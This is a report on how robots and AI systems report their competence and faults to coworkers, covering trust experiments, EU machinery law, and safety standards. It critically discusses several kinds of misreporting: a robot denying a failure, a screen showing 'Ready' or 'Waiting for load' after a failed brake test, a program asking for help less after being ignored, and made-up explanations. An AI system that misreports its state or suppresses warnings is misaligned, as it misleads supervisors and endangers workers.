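The operator who leaves every job to the robot trusts it most and makes twice as many mistakes as the operator in the last row, so a report that only raises trust may do harm. The operator who takes over at random does worst, despite relying on the robot for 80 percent of the jobs, which is exactly its success rate. Trust can match a robot's average ability and still be wrong for particular jobs. Reports are useful because they can help people tell which jobs the robot is likely to get right.

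### A robot that rates its own chances

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested reports of this kind with 155 people recruited online. Each person guided a simulated robot across a grid that stayed dark until the robot got close. They could steer it themselves, switch to automatic control or abort the mission. Debris knocked the robot off course under automatic control, and driving into a crater ended the mission in either mode.

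A mission was worth 5 bonus points. People lost all 5 if it failed, 3 if they aborted it, and a tenth of a point for every step they steered by hand. Since aborting left them 2 points, letting the robot drive was better than aborting as long as it had more than a 40 percent chance of success.

The robot's self-assessment, an estimate of how likely it was to succeed, came from 100 simulated drives over the same ground. Each drive lost 1 point per step, gained 100 at the goal and lost 100 in a crater. The software compared the sum of the positive scores with the sum of the negative ones and turned the ratio into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The participant then read a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

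For example, suppose 90 drives reach the goal in 35 steps and score 65 each, while 10 end in a crater after 20 steps and score −120 each. The positive scores add up to 5,850 and the negative ones to −1,200, so confidence is high. The two totals would be equal in size if about 65 of the 100 drives succeeded. If equal totals correspond to the middle label, "fair", then "fair" here means about a 65 percent chance of success. But the label descriptions defined "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, so a participant who believed that would underrate the robot.

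Some participants received these computed, or "informed", reports, and others received labels the software picked at random. Everyone also completed a set of missions without reports. Separately, some participants had robots that drove well, and others had robots that made a random move about half the time.

#### Fewer failures, more aborted missions

Fewer missions failed and more were aborted with informed reports than with no reports. Conlon and colleagues report an effect size of 0.22 on Cramér's V, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. However, their test statistic (19.8) and number of missions (904) give a value of about 0.15, so the effect may be smaller. The test also assumes the missions are independent, but each person contributed several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

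The aborts make it harder to tell how much the reports helped. Aborting is right when the robot is about to drive into a crater, but some of the aborted missions might have succeeded. Nobody saw how the aborted missions would have ended, so there is no way to tell which aborts were right.

Informed reports barely changed stated trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability were slightly higher, but neither rise was statistically significant. Good driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation. This suggests that people formed their general opinion of the robot by watching it drive, as calibrated trust requires. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), by the same three researchers, reports increased trust from what appears to be the same experiment, so the claim that self-assessments raise trust needs some caution.

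#### People followed the random reports too

To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues counted who made each move:

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{participant}}}$$

Here each *a* is a number of actions. The result is 1 if the robot does all the driving and −1 if the participant does. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, the result is 0.6.

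After a "bad" or "very bad" report, people did more of the driving themselves than after a "good" or "very good" one. When Conlon and colleagues pooled all the reports, including the random ones, they found that people tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate. The control proportion therefore measures how far people follow a report, and it measures calibration only if the report is accurate. People would probably have relied on a robot that overclaims as much as on an honest one, at least for the few missions each person completed.

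The informed reports were also flawed because the simulations, as the paper describes them, assumed that the robot would follow its plan. The robots that drove badly followed their plans only about half the time, so "very good" was an overstatement for them, even though the software had calculated it carefully.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. The 255 participants, recruited online, decided whether to approve trips by a simulated delivery vehicle that a pursuer might catch. Those who received reports on both the likely outcome and the quality of the route planning completed more deliveries on average than the other groups. Their trust was only slightly higher, which Israelsen and colleagues take as a sign of reasonable calibration. The better decisions are stronger evidence of calibration,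 because a small rise in trust could have many causes.

Because people follow reports so readily, somebody has to check the reports against results. Israelsen and colleagues suggest the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A robot that predicts a 90 percent chance of success on each of ten jobs and completes six scores 0.33. If it had predicted 60 percent, it would have scored 0.24. A robot that predicts 10 percent and completes one job in ten scores 0.09, because its reports are accurate even though it usually fails.

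### Updating the report during the job

A robot's forecast at the start of a job can be wrong a minute later if someone leaves a pallet in the aisle. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) programmed a wheeled robot to compare its measured position with its predicted position once a second. If the measurement was improbable enough, the software reran its simulations from the robot's current position and issued a new report.

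In simulated tests, the comparison took about 3 milliseconds and the new assessment about 46 seconds. During those 46 seconds, the old assessment of "very good" would be out of date, so a fleet's screen should show "Reassessing" instead.

The researchers then ran ten demonstrations in which a cardboard box was put in a real robot's path as it drove. The robot stopped and reported "very bad confidence", a supervisor steered it around the box, and the robot reported "very good confidence" and drove to the goal. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who already knew what the reports meant. So the demonstrations show that the system can produce useful reports, but not how a coworker would respond to them. Israelsen and colleagues still list this work among studies with human participants. A follow-up, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, involved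 21 participants and a live robot, but its project page has no results.

### Asking for help at the right moments

A system can also assess each decision within a job and ask for help only when it is likely to be wrong. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, using an image-recognition program rather than a robot. The participants were 16 engineers and scientists from HRL Laboratories, where the researchers also work.

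In each session, a participant saw 50 pictures of things like cats, ships and trucks. The program reported whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to label the picture. The participant then saw the program's own label and its confidence, and rated how much they trusted it.

Every participant worked with two versions of the program, both of which labelled 80 percent of the pictures correctly. One version based its confidence on the probability it had assigned to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other based its confidence on a second neural network that the researchers had trained to tell correct labels from wrong ones. The table gives averages for the first eight participants.

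| Per 50 pictures | Ordinary confidence | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Needless takeovers | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Wrong labels left uncorrected | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Correct labels by the team | 90% | 95% |

With the trained self-assessment, people made about 6 wrong decisions per session instead of 14. They intervened less often when the program was right and more often when it was wrong, so their reliance matched its real ability more closely. This experiment shows that effect more clearly than any other described here.

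Trust was also 34 percent higher with the trained self-assessment, and 52 percent higher among the other eight participants, who worked with a revised system. Some of this increase is reasonable, because a program that asks for help at the right time is a better partner. But participants also rated the performance of the version with the trained self-assessment higher, although both versions mislabelled one picture in five.

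The participants' task was easier than Dana's because they were used to AI and could see whether a picture showed a ship, whereas Dana can't see whether a brake will hold. The program also asked for help less readily after people ignored its requests, which would be dangerous in a robot. At first it asked whenever its confidence was below 50 percent, but it lowered this limit by 5 points each time someone ignored a request, so after six ignored requests it asked only below 20 percent. The revised system decided when to ask by using a network trained to predict whether the person would help.

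That may save time with pictures, but a coworker who walks past six brake warnings needs the seventh just as much. If the fleet control stops warning people because they seldom respond, it is failing to report a known fault. It would be safer to change the form of the warning or tell the operator.

An earlier experiment by Ingram and others found no increase in trust from showing confidence scores. Warmsley and colleagues suspect this was because the scores were poor. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note that little research has compared how well-calibrated and badly calibrated scores affect people's decisions.

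### After people have seen a robot fail

Morales and colleagues tested how a robot's failures affect people's willingness to help it. Each of 64 participants stood across a table from Baxter, a large industrial robot, while it packed groceries. At one point, the robot repeatedly failed to pick up a small cereal box, and the researchers recorded whether the participant reached in to help.

This was the first failure for half of the participants, while the other half had already seen two worse ones. The robot had first thrown a foam potato past them or swung a box close to them, and then crushed a bag of crisps or pushed a full grocery bag off the table. In the first group, 26 of 32 people (81 percent) helped with the cereal box, compared with 19 of 32 (59 percent) in the second.

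The difference barely reached statistical significance in a one-sided test. The second group also faced the cereal box at the end of the session, after spending longer with the robot. Because the robot never admitted a failure, the experiment shows what happens when people see a robot behave dangerously, rather than when they are told about a fault.

It is hard to say whether the second group's trust became better calibrated. Keeping away from a machine that has just thrown something at you is sensible, but Baxter's arms are mechanically designed to be safe around people, and participants had no way of knowing that. A message explaining how hard the arm could hit them might have helped them match their caution to the real danger.

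Much of this did not show up in the questionnaires. Ratings of overall trust did not differ significantly between the types of failure, though people who saw the whole bag fall rated the robot as less predictable and less dependable than those who saw only the crisps crushed. Answers about feeling unsafe were similar in every group, even though 53 of the 64 participants visibly moved away from the robot during its throwing or swinging failure.

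#### What a facial expression adds

Half the participants saw a face on the robot's screen. It looked happy while the work went well, angry during the throwing or swinging, and sad after the robot dropped the cereal box. Of the 32 people who saw the face, 24 helped, compared with 21 of the 32 who didn't see it, a difference that could easily be chance. In the interviews, some people took the expressions to mean that the robot was angry at them or sad about struggling with its task. An angry face can suggest that the coworker did something wrong when the robot has malfunctioned.

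When Morales and colleagues asked how the robot should report a problem, 29 people suggested a spoken message, twice as many as suggested facial expressions. This fits the museum experiment, where people understood speech and gestures better than lights. Kwon and colleagues designed movements that show what a stuck robot was trying to do, and Morales and colleagues report that these movements made people more willing to help it.

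### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

After a failure, a robot can also try to win back trust with a spoken or displayed message, which researchers call trust repair. Most experiments compare apologies, denials, explanations and promises to do better. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) found that apologies had restored trust in three earlier studies but not in three others. In *Robots who goof*, an article about research at the University of Michigan, Thomas reports that the best strategy depends partly on how human the robot looks.

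In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 240 people each work alongside a robot that made mistakes at set points and then responded with one of these kinds of message. After three mistakes, none of them had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denials did worst. Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’* reports that participants "lost trust" in the robot, which is a stronger claim than that their trust did not fully recover.

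Fully restoring trust would often be a mistake anyway. Suppose Dana trusts a robot as much as if she had seen it complete 19 of 20 jobs, or 95 percent. She then sees it complete seven of its next ten. The combined record is 26 out of 30, so she should now expect it to succeed about 87 percent of the time. If the robot hasn't changed, it would have to complete 50 jobs in a row to bring the figure back to 95 percent. An apology that restored her trust at once would leave her trusting the robot too much.

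The record should count for less after a real repair. "Gripper replaced, 200 test lifts without a drop" gives Dana a reason to trust the robot again, because the failures came from a part that is no longer there. Judged as status reports, the four strategies differ a great deal:

| Message after a dropped crate | What it reports about the robot | When it is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry about that" | Almost nothing | Rarely, but it can stand in for information people need |
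| "I did not drop it" | That no failure took place | Whenever the robot did drop the crate |
| "The gripper lost suction" | A cause, which someone can check | If the system has no evidence for that cause |
| "It won't happen again" | That the risk has gone | If nobody has fixed or tested anything |

*Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) supports the last row. People trusted a robot significantly less when it had broken a promise than when it had given a general apology. This is roughly how people should respond if their trust is calibrated, because the broken promise showed that the robot's reports were unreliable as well as its work. In the University of Michigan's account of the "three strikes" research, Esterwood likewise advises that a robot should master a task before trying to regain people's trust.

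Morales and colleagues cite an experiment by Correia and others in which a robot's justification for a failure improved its perceived trustworthiness only if the failure was not very severe. The content of the explanation probably matters too. "The scanner did not detect you" describes a technical limit, while "The delivery had priority" describes a choice made by the people who run the fleet. If the second message does more lasting damage to trust, that is justified, because the same choice will put coworkers at risk again.

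### Following a robot that has visibly failed

People can also trust a robot too much, even after seeing it fail. The best-known demonstration is an experiment by Robinette and others, which Morales and colleagues summarise. A guide robot first gave participants wrong directions. The researchers then simulated an emergency and encouraged the participants to follow the same robot, and they all did.

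Morales and colleagues caution that participants may not have believed they were in danger. Someone who suspects that the emergency is staged loses nothing by going along with it. That would make the experiment weaker evidence about trust, but it is still a reason for caution about reliance, because a worker may follow a robot whether or not she trusts it if it is the only guidance available or the site's rules seem to require it.

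A fleet may therefore need to do more than disclose a fault. The participants had already seen that the robot gave bad directions, so a screen reading "Navigation fault" would have added little. The message "Do not follow this robot. Use the exit behind you" would at least have given them an alternative. A robot that can move should also stop acting as a guide once its own data show it is lost.

Friendly behaviour can add to the problem. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) discusses machines that make conversation to build rapport, which helped restore trust when it came after a task. The paper warns that the same method can raise trust beyond what a less capable machine deserves, and that workers may take politeness as a sign of integrity even if it does nothing to keep them safe. Such talk can only raise trust, because it contains no information about the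 robot's brakes.

### The case against telling people

A site manager might object that people will stop using a robot that keeps reporting its weaknesses. Suppose a robot does 100 jobs and flags 10 of them as doubtful, and 4 of those 10 would in fact fail. If people do the flagged jobs by hand at 10 minutes each, they spend 100 minutes. If each failure would have taken up an hour, they also save 240 minutes. But the manager is right if the warnings make people avoid the robot for the other 90 jobs too, because they then spend another 900 minutes on work it could have done.

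The dispute therefore depends on whether distrust is limited to the flagged jobs, and the experiments offer some evidence that it is. Conlon's participants took more control after bad reports and gave it back after good ones, and their stated trust did not fall. Warmsley's participants made less than half as many needless takeovers when the requests for help were accurate. Both results depend on selective reports. A robot that flagged every job would cause the same problems as the false alarms discussed earlier.

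The University of Michigan's account describes a real danger of disuse, because people may bypass a robot that has since improved. But the participants had experienced the robot's mistakes directly, so silence would not have hidden them, and denial did worst. Silence preserves trust only when people can't see the fault, as with Dana's brake, and that trust lasts only until somebody gets hurt.

There is much less evidence about stress. None of these experiments compared stress levels between coworkers who received fault reports and coworkers who didn't. The people who backed away from Baxter were reacting to its movements, and the air traffic controllers who reported extra workload were dealing with false alerts. "Brake fault" on a passing robot would probably worry people more than "Do not load. Help is on the way", since the second message includes an instruction, but someone should test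 this.

Blame can fall on the coworker as well as the company. If the log shows that a robot displayed "Do not load" at 3:40 and Dana loaded it at 3:41, her employer may hold her responsible for what followed, even if she had little choice because of the queue behind her. A vendor could add warnings mainly to shift responsibility onto the people who ignore them. This is a good reason to stop a dangerous robot automatically instead of relying on a message, but a poor reason to hide the fault. In the study of robot deception, most people who read about the secret recordings also named the property's owner or manager as a deceiver, so an employer that hides a fault may face more blame once people find out.

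### One robot's failure and the rest of the fleet

After one robot's brake fails, Dana has to decide whether to trust the other 39. Psychologists call it component-specific trust when people judge each machine separately, and system-wide trust when one machine's errors affect their trust in all of them. Either can be right, depending on why the robot failed.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a site has received a faulty batch of brake pads. If it has, 40 percent of its robots have bad brakes; otherwise, 2 percent do. Before any failure, each robot has about a 4 percent chance of having a bad brake. After one bad brake turns up, the chance of a faulty batch rises to about 50 percent, and the chance that each of the other robots has a bad brake rises to 21 percent. It is then reasonable to distrust the whole fleet. If a technician finds that the failed robot had missed its pad change,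 the chance for the others falls back to about 4 percent.

Fleet control can help by reporting which robots a fault is likely to affect. The message "T-117 missed its pad change. All other robots are up to date" lets people keep using the rest. "Faulty pads in 16 robots. Do not load any robot with a red tag" is more alarming but just as useful. If the cause is still unknown, a message that mentions only T-117 implies that the other robots are fine, even though nobody has checked them.

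The experiments described here offer only indirect evidence on whether people make this distinction. Warmsley's participants trusted one image program more than another of equal accuracy, so they did not treat the two as one system. But the programs had different names, R2D2 and Wall-E, and participants encountered them in separate sessions. Identical robots that pass Dana in the same aisle would be harder to tell apart.

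Morales and colleagues asked participants whether they still trusted robots in general. The answers did not depend on whether the dangerous failures came early or late. But everyone had seen a dangerous failure by the time they answered, so the comparison can't show whether such failures lower trust in other robots. Conlon's study can't show this either, because although its robots came in different colours, all the robots a participant met had the same driving skill, apart from one practice robot. A proper test would have the same person work with a faulty robot and several sound ones, and measure how often they watched or avoided each.

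Trust can also spread to robots that haven't earned it. If 39 robots stop safely beside Dana every day, she will probably expect the fortieth to do the same. All of Conlon's participants practised with a robot that drove well, even those who were then given robots that drove badly, and the study did not measure how long that first impression lasted. A visible number on each robot would help Dana match both warnings and good records to the right machine.

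### Short experiments and long jobs

Conlon's participants completed about eight short missions each. Warmsley's saw 50 pictures in each of two sessions, and Morales's spent no more than an hour in the laboratory. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) describes an outdoor study of a robot that engaged passers-by when it was uncertain. The study ran for nine days at three locations, and the researchers kept changing its design as they learned from it. Passers-by also differ from coworkers, who meet the same robots every shift and can't choose to avoid them.

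None of these studies followed workers for months, and the results could change in either direction over a longer period. People might learn to ignore a robot's reports if "very good" often proves wrong, which Conlon's participants had little chance to do. Or they might stop reading the reports after many uneventful shifts.

Even months of observation may be too short to capture rare faults. If a site has 20 brake faults a year and 60 people share the floor, each person will encounter one about every three years on average. Until then, a worker's trust in the brake warning will come from training and from what colleagues say, neither of which the experiments included.

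A site could collect some of this evidence itself by recording when operators take over and when they leave a robot alone. But a takeover usually hides what the robot would have done. Warmsley and colleagues avoided this problem because their program labelled every picture, even when a person had already done so. For harmless jobs, a site could do something similar by having someone watch while the robot finishes a random sample of the jobs it flagged as doubtful. For a brake on a ramp, the site would have to test the robot empty and on level ground.

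## What law and standards require robots to tell people

In the European Union, the main product safety law for robots is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). Manufacturers must meet the safety requirements in its Annex III before they sell a machine. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The first printed version gave 14 January, but the consultancy IBF Solutions lists the corrected dates. The EU amended the Regulation in July 2026 but kept the January date, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and a paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly confirm. Robots that reached the market earlier under the old Machinery Directive don't have to meet the new rules, so a site may go on using them for years.

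### What a machine must tell the people around it

Annex III requires manufacturers, "where relevant", to adapt certain machines to communicate their planned actions comprehensibly to operators, such as what the machine "is going to do and why". This comes close to a legal duty to signal intent, but it has two limits.

The requirement covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. A robot that keeps learning on the job clearly qualifies. One that follows an engineer's fixed rules probably doesn't, even if it drives long distances by itself. The Regulation's definitions don't settle whether a robot qualifies if it uses a neural network that the manufacturer trained once and then froze.

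The duty is also owed only to operators, which the Regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. Dana might count as one while she loads the robot, but a colleague walking past or a hospital visitor does not. The Regulation calls them "exposed persons" if they are in the danger zone, and they most need to know which way the robot will turn.

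If neither a person nor the machine can check that the danger zone is empty, the machine must warn exposed people by sound or light before it starts, early enough for them to get away. For mobile machinery, however, a later clause limits this warning to reversing. Remote-controlled machines must signal their movements unless the manufacturer protects people by other means. An autonomous robot must work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. A robot with a good scanner may therefore not need a floor arrow, voice or turn light, unless the risk assessment shows a remaining danger that requires a warning.

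Under the broader rule on faults, an unsupervised machine must be able to warn people by sound or light if a fault could endanger them. The warning must be unambiguous and easy to perceive, and the operator must be able to check at any time that the warning device works. A dangerously worn brake seems to fall under this rule. The rule doesn't specify how probable a fault must be before the warning goes off, so the manufacturer has to choose that threshold.

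### What the supervisor must be able to see

The European Union requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, "where relevant", a function that lets a supervisor receive information remotely. In a fleet, the supervisor is the operator at the fleet control's screen. The information must give "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations, present or impending, that require intervention.

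This provision comes closer than any other in Annex III to requiring honest reports. A screen that shows T-117 at the top of the ramp when it has already reached the dock would violate it. Recording a failed brake test only in the log would probably violate it too, because a robot with a weak brake above a ramp is an impending danger that someone has to deal with. It is less clear whether showing the battery at 62 percent when the data support only 45 would be a violation, because that depends on whether "operation" includes the battery.

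The Regulation also forbids the machine to operate when the supervisory function is not active. This may conflict with the behavior of many fleets, because under the VDA 5050 message format, a robot that loses contact continues to the last released waypoint. A manufacturer could argue that a short gap in supervision is acceptable because the Regulation defines supervision as "non permanent". The Regulation sets no maximum length for such a gap, but it requires that a lost connection never lead to a hazardous situation.

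Self-evolving machines must also be able to record data on their software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year. The record serves "exclusively" to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the rules. Dana and her safety representative get no access to it under this provision. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, by the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), describes an invented accident in which this would matter. A forklift's AI fails to recognise a person and the emergency brake never engages. No warning explains the failure, and the driver has no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

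### The AI requirements due by August 2028

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was meant to add requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. In July 2026, the EU removed machinery from the part of the Act that applies those requirements directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into Annex III, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

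Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The move is only one cause of the wait, since the same law also set August 2028 as the starting date for AI in the other products that remain under the Act. The content of the rules poses a greater risk to workers than the delay. Ståhl and Romani warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking, in which case no later rule on records or incidents would cover it.

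### Safety standards for different kinds of robot

Annex III sets goals, and manufacturers usually turn to technical standards for the details. These standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

The main standard for transport robots like Dana's is ISO 3691-4. The final draft of its current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), covers "autonomous mobile robots" by name. It has separate clauses on braking, detecting people, warning systems, and automatic, manual and maintenance modes. Its treatment of how robots respond to faults draws on ISO 13849-1, which defines the grades for diagnostic coverage.

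The standard does not cover the extra hazards of public zones, which it defines as spaces open to people without specific training. A hospital corridor with visitors fits that definition. It also excludes the extra hazards of freezers, where batteries lose voltage under load, and sets no requirements for power sources. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the published edition also excludes power sources. The draft's annex on European law refers to the old Machinery Directive, so it was not written to match the new rules on supervisors and planned actions. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists the standard as due for revision, with a new draft under way.

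In the United States, ANSI/A3 R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, with separate parts for manufacturers and installers. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms and the cells they work in, so it matters to a fleet mainly when a mobile base carries an arm. Its 2011 edition already required a robot's controls to clearly indicate states such as power on, fault detected and automatic operation, but a "fault detected" signal doesn't show whether a coworker can safely touch the arm.

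Robots that balance on two legs or two wheels need different rules for stopping. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut the energy to its motors once it has stopped, but a balancing robot that did so would fall over. The Regulation therefore allows a machine to stop with the power on if it monitors and maintains the stopped condition. In 2025, ISO was still drafting a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. Until a standard settles these questions, manufacturers have to decide how a robot should warn people that it may fall and how far away they should stand.

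### What the indicator colours mean

ISO 3691-4 refers to IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which gives each colour of indicator light a meaning. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Colour | Standard meaning | Expected response | Example on a transport robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Emergency or hazardous condition | Act immediately | The brake test has failed |
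| Yellow | Abnormal condition that may become critical | Watch or intervene | The brake pad is nearly worn out |
| Blue | Condition that requires the operator to act | Carry out the required action | A person must reset the robot |
| Green | Normal condition | None required | The robot is working normally |
| White | Neutral, for other conditions | Monitor | Manual mode is on |

A machine may flash a light for emphasis, whether to attract attention, request immediate action, or show that its actual state differs from the one it was ordered into.

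Green therefore means "normal", which is weaker than "safe to load", and the standard does not specify which measurements determine when the light comes on. The colour code also leaves little room for signalling what a robot is about to do. For example, the museum robot's yellow light for an ordinary turn conflicts with the code, although drivers are used to amber indicators on cars.

### Grading a warehouse robot under IEEE 7001

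IEEE 7001, a standard published in 2021 by the engineers' association IEEE, includes honesty in its definition of transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and defines transparency as the transfer to a stakeholder of information "which is honest", concerns the causes of some action or decision, and takes a form meaningful to that person. False or deceptive information does not comply.

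The standard grades a system separately for five groups of people, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most achievable. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the five levels as running from minimally acceptable to stringent. Under the draft, an invented version of T-117 might receive these grades:

| Group | Level | Why it gets this level | What the next level would need |
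|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | A manual sets out how it behaves in different circumstances | An interactive simulation |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | It is plainly a machine and announces itself as a robot | Information about what its cameras record |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | The manufacturer can show how it tested the design | A simulation model of the robot |
| Accident investigators | 2 | It records its surroundings and keeps a dated log of sensor readings, commands and motor outputs | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
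| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1 | The manufacturer has certified quality management | An ethical risk assessment |

For investigators, each level requires the ones below it, so T-117 would fall to level 0 if it had the same detailed log but no recording of its surroundings. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a manufacturer could skip the simulation and go straight to level 3, a function that answers "why did you just do that?"

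A manufacturer can comply by reaching level 1 for only one group, and Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading. They recommend choosing the levels through a risk assessment and setting higher levels for safety-critical systems. Level 1 for users looks too low for a robot that carries 200 kilograms down a ramp.

The grades also wouldn't change if T-117 showed "Ready" with a worn brake. An assessor checks whether the manual, the log or the explanation function exists, not whether each message matches the robot's evidence. An explanation function could make matters worse if its answers came from a language model and included a made-up reason. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that explanations generated by the system can introduce errors, and that explanations can make people overconfident.

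### Signalling, stopping and reporting truthfully

A robot can fulfil one of these duties and fail at the others. Suppose T-117 fails its brake test on level ground, stops, and flashes yellow while its screen reads "Waiting for load". It has stopped safely and signalled, but its report is false. If it displayed "Brake too weak, do not load" and then drove on towards the ramp, it would be dangerous despite its accurate report.

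| Duty | How far the texts cover it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Show a signal | Required for dangerous faults in unsupervised machines, and in some other cases | The signal is visible but doesn't match the evidence |
| Stop safely on a fault | Covered most fully, through rules on control systems, braking, and loss of power or connection | Nobody learns why the robot stopped |
| Report truthfully | Required in part for the supervisor's view, and in IEEE 7001's voluntary definition | The coworker's screen gives false reassurance |

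The Machinery Regulation puts removing hazards first, protecting people from those that remain second, and informing people last. This order is sensible because a robot that is prevented from moving protects even people who never look at its screen. It also helps explain why the rules on stopping are much more detailed than the rules on accurate reporting. Information needed to control a machine must be "unambiguous and easily understood", but a wrong number can meet both requirements.

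None of these texts requires a battery or health figure to be accurate to within a given margin. The Regulation's section on batteries covers leaking acid, vapours, disconnection, and collisions on the way to the charger. But the Regulation does require manufacturers who state a noise or vibration level in the instructions to state its uncertainty, so a similar requirement for state of charge would be easy to write.

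A battery meter that showed 45 percent when the battery held 25 percent would break no numerical limit. The manufacturer could still be in breach if the robot lost power on a ramp and rolled, because a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation. The AI requirements due by 2028 should address poor accuracy, but only in high-risk AI, which could include a vision system that detects people but is unlikely to include an ordinary battery meter.

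The Regulation does give buyers some ways to check a machine. Where applicable, users must be able to test its safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment the tests require. The instructions must, where appropriate, list the parts that wear and the criteria for replacing them. A site manager can cite these provisions to demand a brake test and a minimum brake pad thickness in writing.

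### What employers must tell workers and put in accident reports

Employers also have duties to inform workers, which can fill some of the gaps. Under the EU's Framework Directive on safety at work (89/391/EEC), they must inform workers about risks and protective measures, and must warn anyone exposed to serious and imminent danger as soon as possible. The Work Equipment Directive (2009/104/EC) requires them to make workers aware of dangers from equipment in their immediate work area, even if they don't use it themselves. This includes colleagues who only walk past the robot, who aren't covered by the duty to communicate planned actions. An employer who knows about the worn brake isn't excused from these duties because the robot's screen didn't show the problem.

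Under the EU's AI Act, employers who use software outside the high-risk category, such as a language model that summarises a shift, must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. They do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and on rules for certain equipment. Its rules for powered industrial trucks require employers to examine trucks at least daily and to take any unsafe one out of service until it is repaired. Where these rules apply to a transport robot, an employer must take an unsafe robot out of service even if it is showing a yellow warning light. OSHA wrote the rules mainly for vehicles with drivers, so employers have to check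 whether they cover a particular robot.

US employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours. They have 24 hours to report a work-related amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission. The report must include the employer's name, the place and time, the type of event and a brief description of it, the number and names of the workers affected, and a contact person. A separate injury record covers what the worker was doing, what happened, and which object or substance caused the harm.

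In the EU, employers must keep a list of accidents that leave a worker unfit for work for more than three working days and draw up reports for the authorities. National law determines what those reports contain. The future machinery rules on serious AI incidents will add to these duties, but they are product rules and will mainly concern manufacturers.

The US forms and the EU directives don't specifically require the employer to record what the robot reported before the accident. "Robot failed to stop on ramp and struck worker" could be a complete description for OSHA's purposes, even if the screen showed "Ready" and the log contained a failed brake test. Investigators can ask for both, but a log kept for only two weeks may be gone by then, so an employer should save the robot's messages and a record of its display on the day of the accident.

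## Testing whether the reports are true

A site that wants to test its fleet's reports has to keep three questions apart, because each needs different evidence.

| Question | What to compare the report with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | The state of the world | Ground truth, meaning an independent measurement such as a technician's gauge |
| Is it honest? | What the system's own data supported when it sent the report | The logs of the robot and the fleet control |
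| Do people understand it? | What coworkers take it to mean | Their answers and their behaviour |

A report can be accurate, honest or easily understood without being all three. "Brakes checked: OK", sent after a test that never measured the grip, is accurate if the brake happens to be good, but it isn't honest. A reading of 4 millimetres from a dusty sensor is honest but wrong. A yellow light that sweeps along the robot before a left turn can be accurate and honest even if most people in the aisle misread it.

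To test understanding, a supervisor could show the robot's screen to 30 coworkers and ask each of them what they would do next. If 27 answer correctly, the share of all the site's workers who would answer correctly is probably between 73 and 98 percent. People don't always do what they say they would, so the supervisor should also run drills in which a working robot displays "Do not load", and count how many people load it anyway. The message shown in a drill is false, so workers should know beforehand that the site runs drills.

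### Message conformance

The easiest test checks whether a robot's messages follow the agreed format. VDA publishes schemas, which are files that let a program check each VDA 5050 message for missing fields and impossible values. Where a schema and the written specification differ, the specification applies, so a message can pass this check and still violate the specification.

A tester also has to provoke events. Pressing the emergency stop, changing the load and switching to manual mode should each trigger a state message. Messages should be no more than 30 seconds apart, and the tester should check for missing numbers in the message sequence. Some rules link several fields. For example, a robot that sets "localized" to "false" must also report a localization error at the level FATAL, so a tester can make a robot lose its position and check for both the field value and the error.

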